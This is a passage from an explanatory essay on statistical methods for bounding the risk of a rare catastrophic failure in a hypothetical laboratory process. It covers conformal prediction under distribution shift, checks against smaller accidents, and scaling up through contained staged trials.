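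The laboratory can see from the range that the original figure of 1 in 200,000 came from an assumption rather than evidence. A single posterior doesn't show this, particularly when its confidence comes from a preference for simple theories. But someone has to choose which priors to include. If the set contained every possible prior, the range would run from 0 to 50% however little reason there was to believe the rival theory. No choice of priors helps if the dangerous theory isn't among the theories considered.

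### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not require a true theory. It uses a predictor's errors on past cases to set the width of its intervals. Suppose a laboratory has predictions and measurements of the peak temperature in 99 past runs not used in training. It sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and finds that the 95th is 12 °C. It reports each new prediction with an interval of ±12 °C, which contains the true temperature at least 95% of the time.

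The guarantee follows from counting. If the new run is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95. This works for any predictor, however bad its theories, but a bad predictor gets wide intervals.

At the level of safety the laboratory wants, the method has the same difficulty as ordinary testing, because it needs at least 9,999 past cases to guarantee that only 1 in 10,000 intervals will miss. With fewer cases, the interval has to be infinitely wide. The guarantee is also an average over cases and doesn't apply to any particular run.

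*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that guaranteed coverage falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − ρ when the distribution of new cases differs from that of the past data. Here ρ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If α is 0.01% and ρ is 1%, the permitted error rate rises about 100-fold, to 1.01%. If the past data contain nothing like the new process, ρ is 1 and the guarantee disappears.

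Acting on the predictions can cause such a change. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that updating a system's safety margins may alter its behaviour and so invalidate the guarantee behind those margins. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies the same problem in protein design, where engineers use a model's predictions to choose which proteins to make.

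Their solution gives more weight to past cases that the search would likely choose. It restores the coverage guarantee if nature's rules stay the same and the old data could have included the new designs. But about 82% of the time, a random sample of 1,000 past designs would contain none of the 20 designs from the earlier search. The new case would then have all the weight, and the interval would be infinitely wide. Such an interval is little help in choosing a design, but it correctly reflects the lack of relevant evidence in the past cases.

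Prinster and colleagues use similar weights to limit how far an agent departs from a policy already known to be safe. Their method caps how much more likely any action can become under the new policy, and uses data from the safe policy to choose the cap. If the safe policy fails once in 10,000 actions and the cap is tenfold, the new policy can fail at most once in 1,000.

Tests on medical questions, active learning and the design of biological molecules gave good results. Moderate limits on risk sometimes improved the designs, because the agent spent fewer trials on molecules that nobody could make. In those tasks a failure wastes only one trial, so it is sensible to aim for a tolerable average failure rate, but for the laboratory a single failure could be irreversible.

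### Checking predictions about smaller accidents

Posterior predictive checks compare data simulated from a fitted model with real data. Nobody has data from the full-scale process, but the theory behind it may also predict smaller, more common events. Ord and colleagues recommend checking those predictions where a risk estimate provides them.

Suppose the standard theory predicts about two brief, harmless flare-ups in 1,000 small trials, but the laboratory's records show 15. If the theory were right, the chance of at least 15 would be about 4 in a billion. The laboratory would have good reason to distrust the theory's forecast for the full-scale run, even without knowing what was wrong with the theory. This check can reveal that a theory is missing, which neither the worst-case rule nor a set of priors can do. But it works only if the unknown mechanism causes small accidents before a large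 one. Two flare-ups would match the standard theory's prediction but would not rule out a mechanism that starts only at full scale.

### Starting with a small experiment

A small experiment can produce evidence that all these methods lack. Suppose the laboratory can run the process in a sealed chamber, at a scale where it could contain any accident. The rival theory gives a 90% chance of a characteristic burst of heat, and the standard theory gives 1%. If the burst appears, the odds in favour of the rival theory rise by a factor of 90, and the predicted risk of the full-scale run rises to about 1 in 2,200, which would lead the guardrail to block the run. If no burst appears, the risk falls to about 1 in 2 million.

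This also makes the worst-case rule more practical. The laboratory can work out what the most worrying theory predicts for a contained trial and then run the trial, instead of treating the theory as a final veto. A theory that predicts an early warning sign can lose support quickly if the sign doesn't appear. A theory with an arbitrary exception for the full-scale run makes no new prediction about the trial, so people would still have to decide whether to ignore it. The trial might also produce a result that no theory on the list predicted, which would show that the list was incomplete before anyone relied on it at full scale.

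Aviation provides a precedent for scaling up in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that one family of airliners had made more than 62 million flights, while tests before certification might include only about 1,000. Those tests can't support a prediction for the aircraft's whole lifetime, but together with evidence about the software's quality, they can support one for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then supports a prediction for the next six, with a larger fleet.

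The laboratory could similarly move from 1% of full scale to 10% and then to 100%, checking the predictor's forecasts at each stage. This would work well if any danger grew gradually. If the process could run away only above a critical size, both theories would predict uneventful small trials, so even a hundred of them would not change the odds between the theories. Some experiments have no safe small version. An organism that can reproduce in the wild may spread as surely from ten individuals as from a million, so the trial would have to stay inside a sealed environment. The laboratory would still have to judge whether conditions outside differ in a way that matters.
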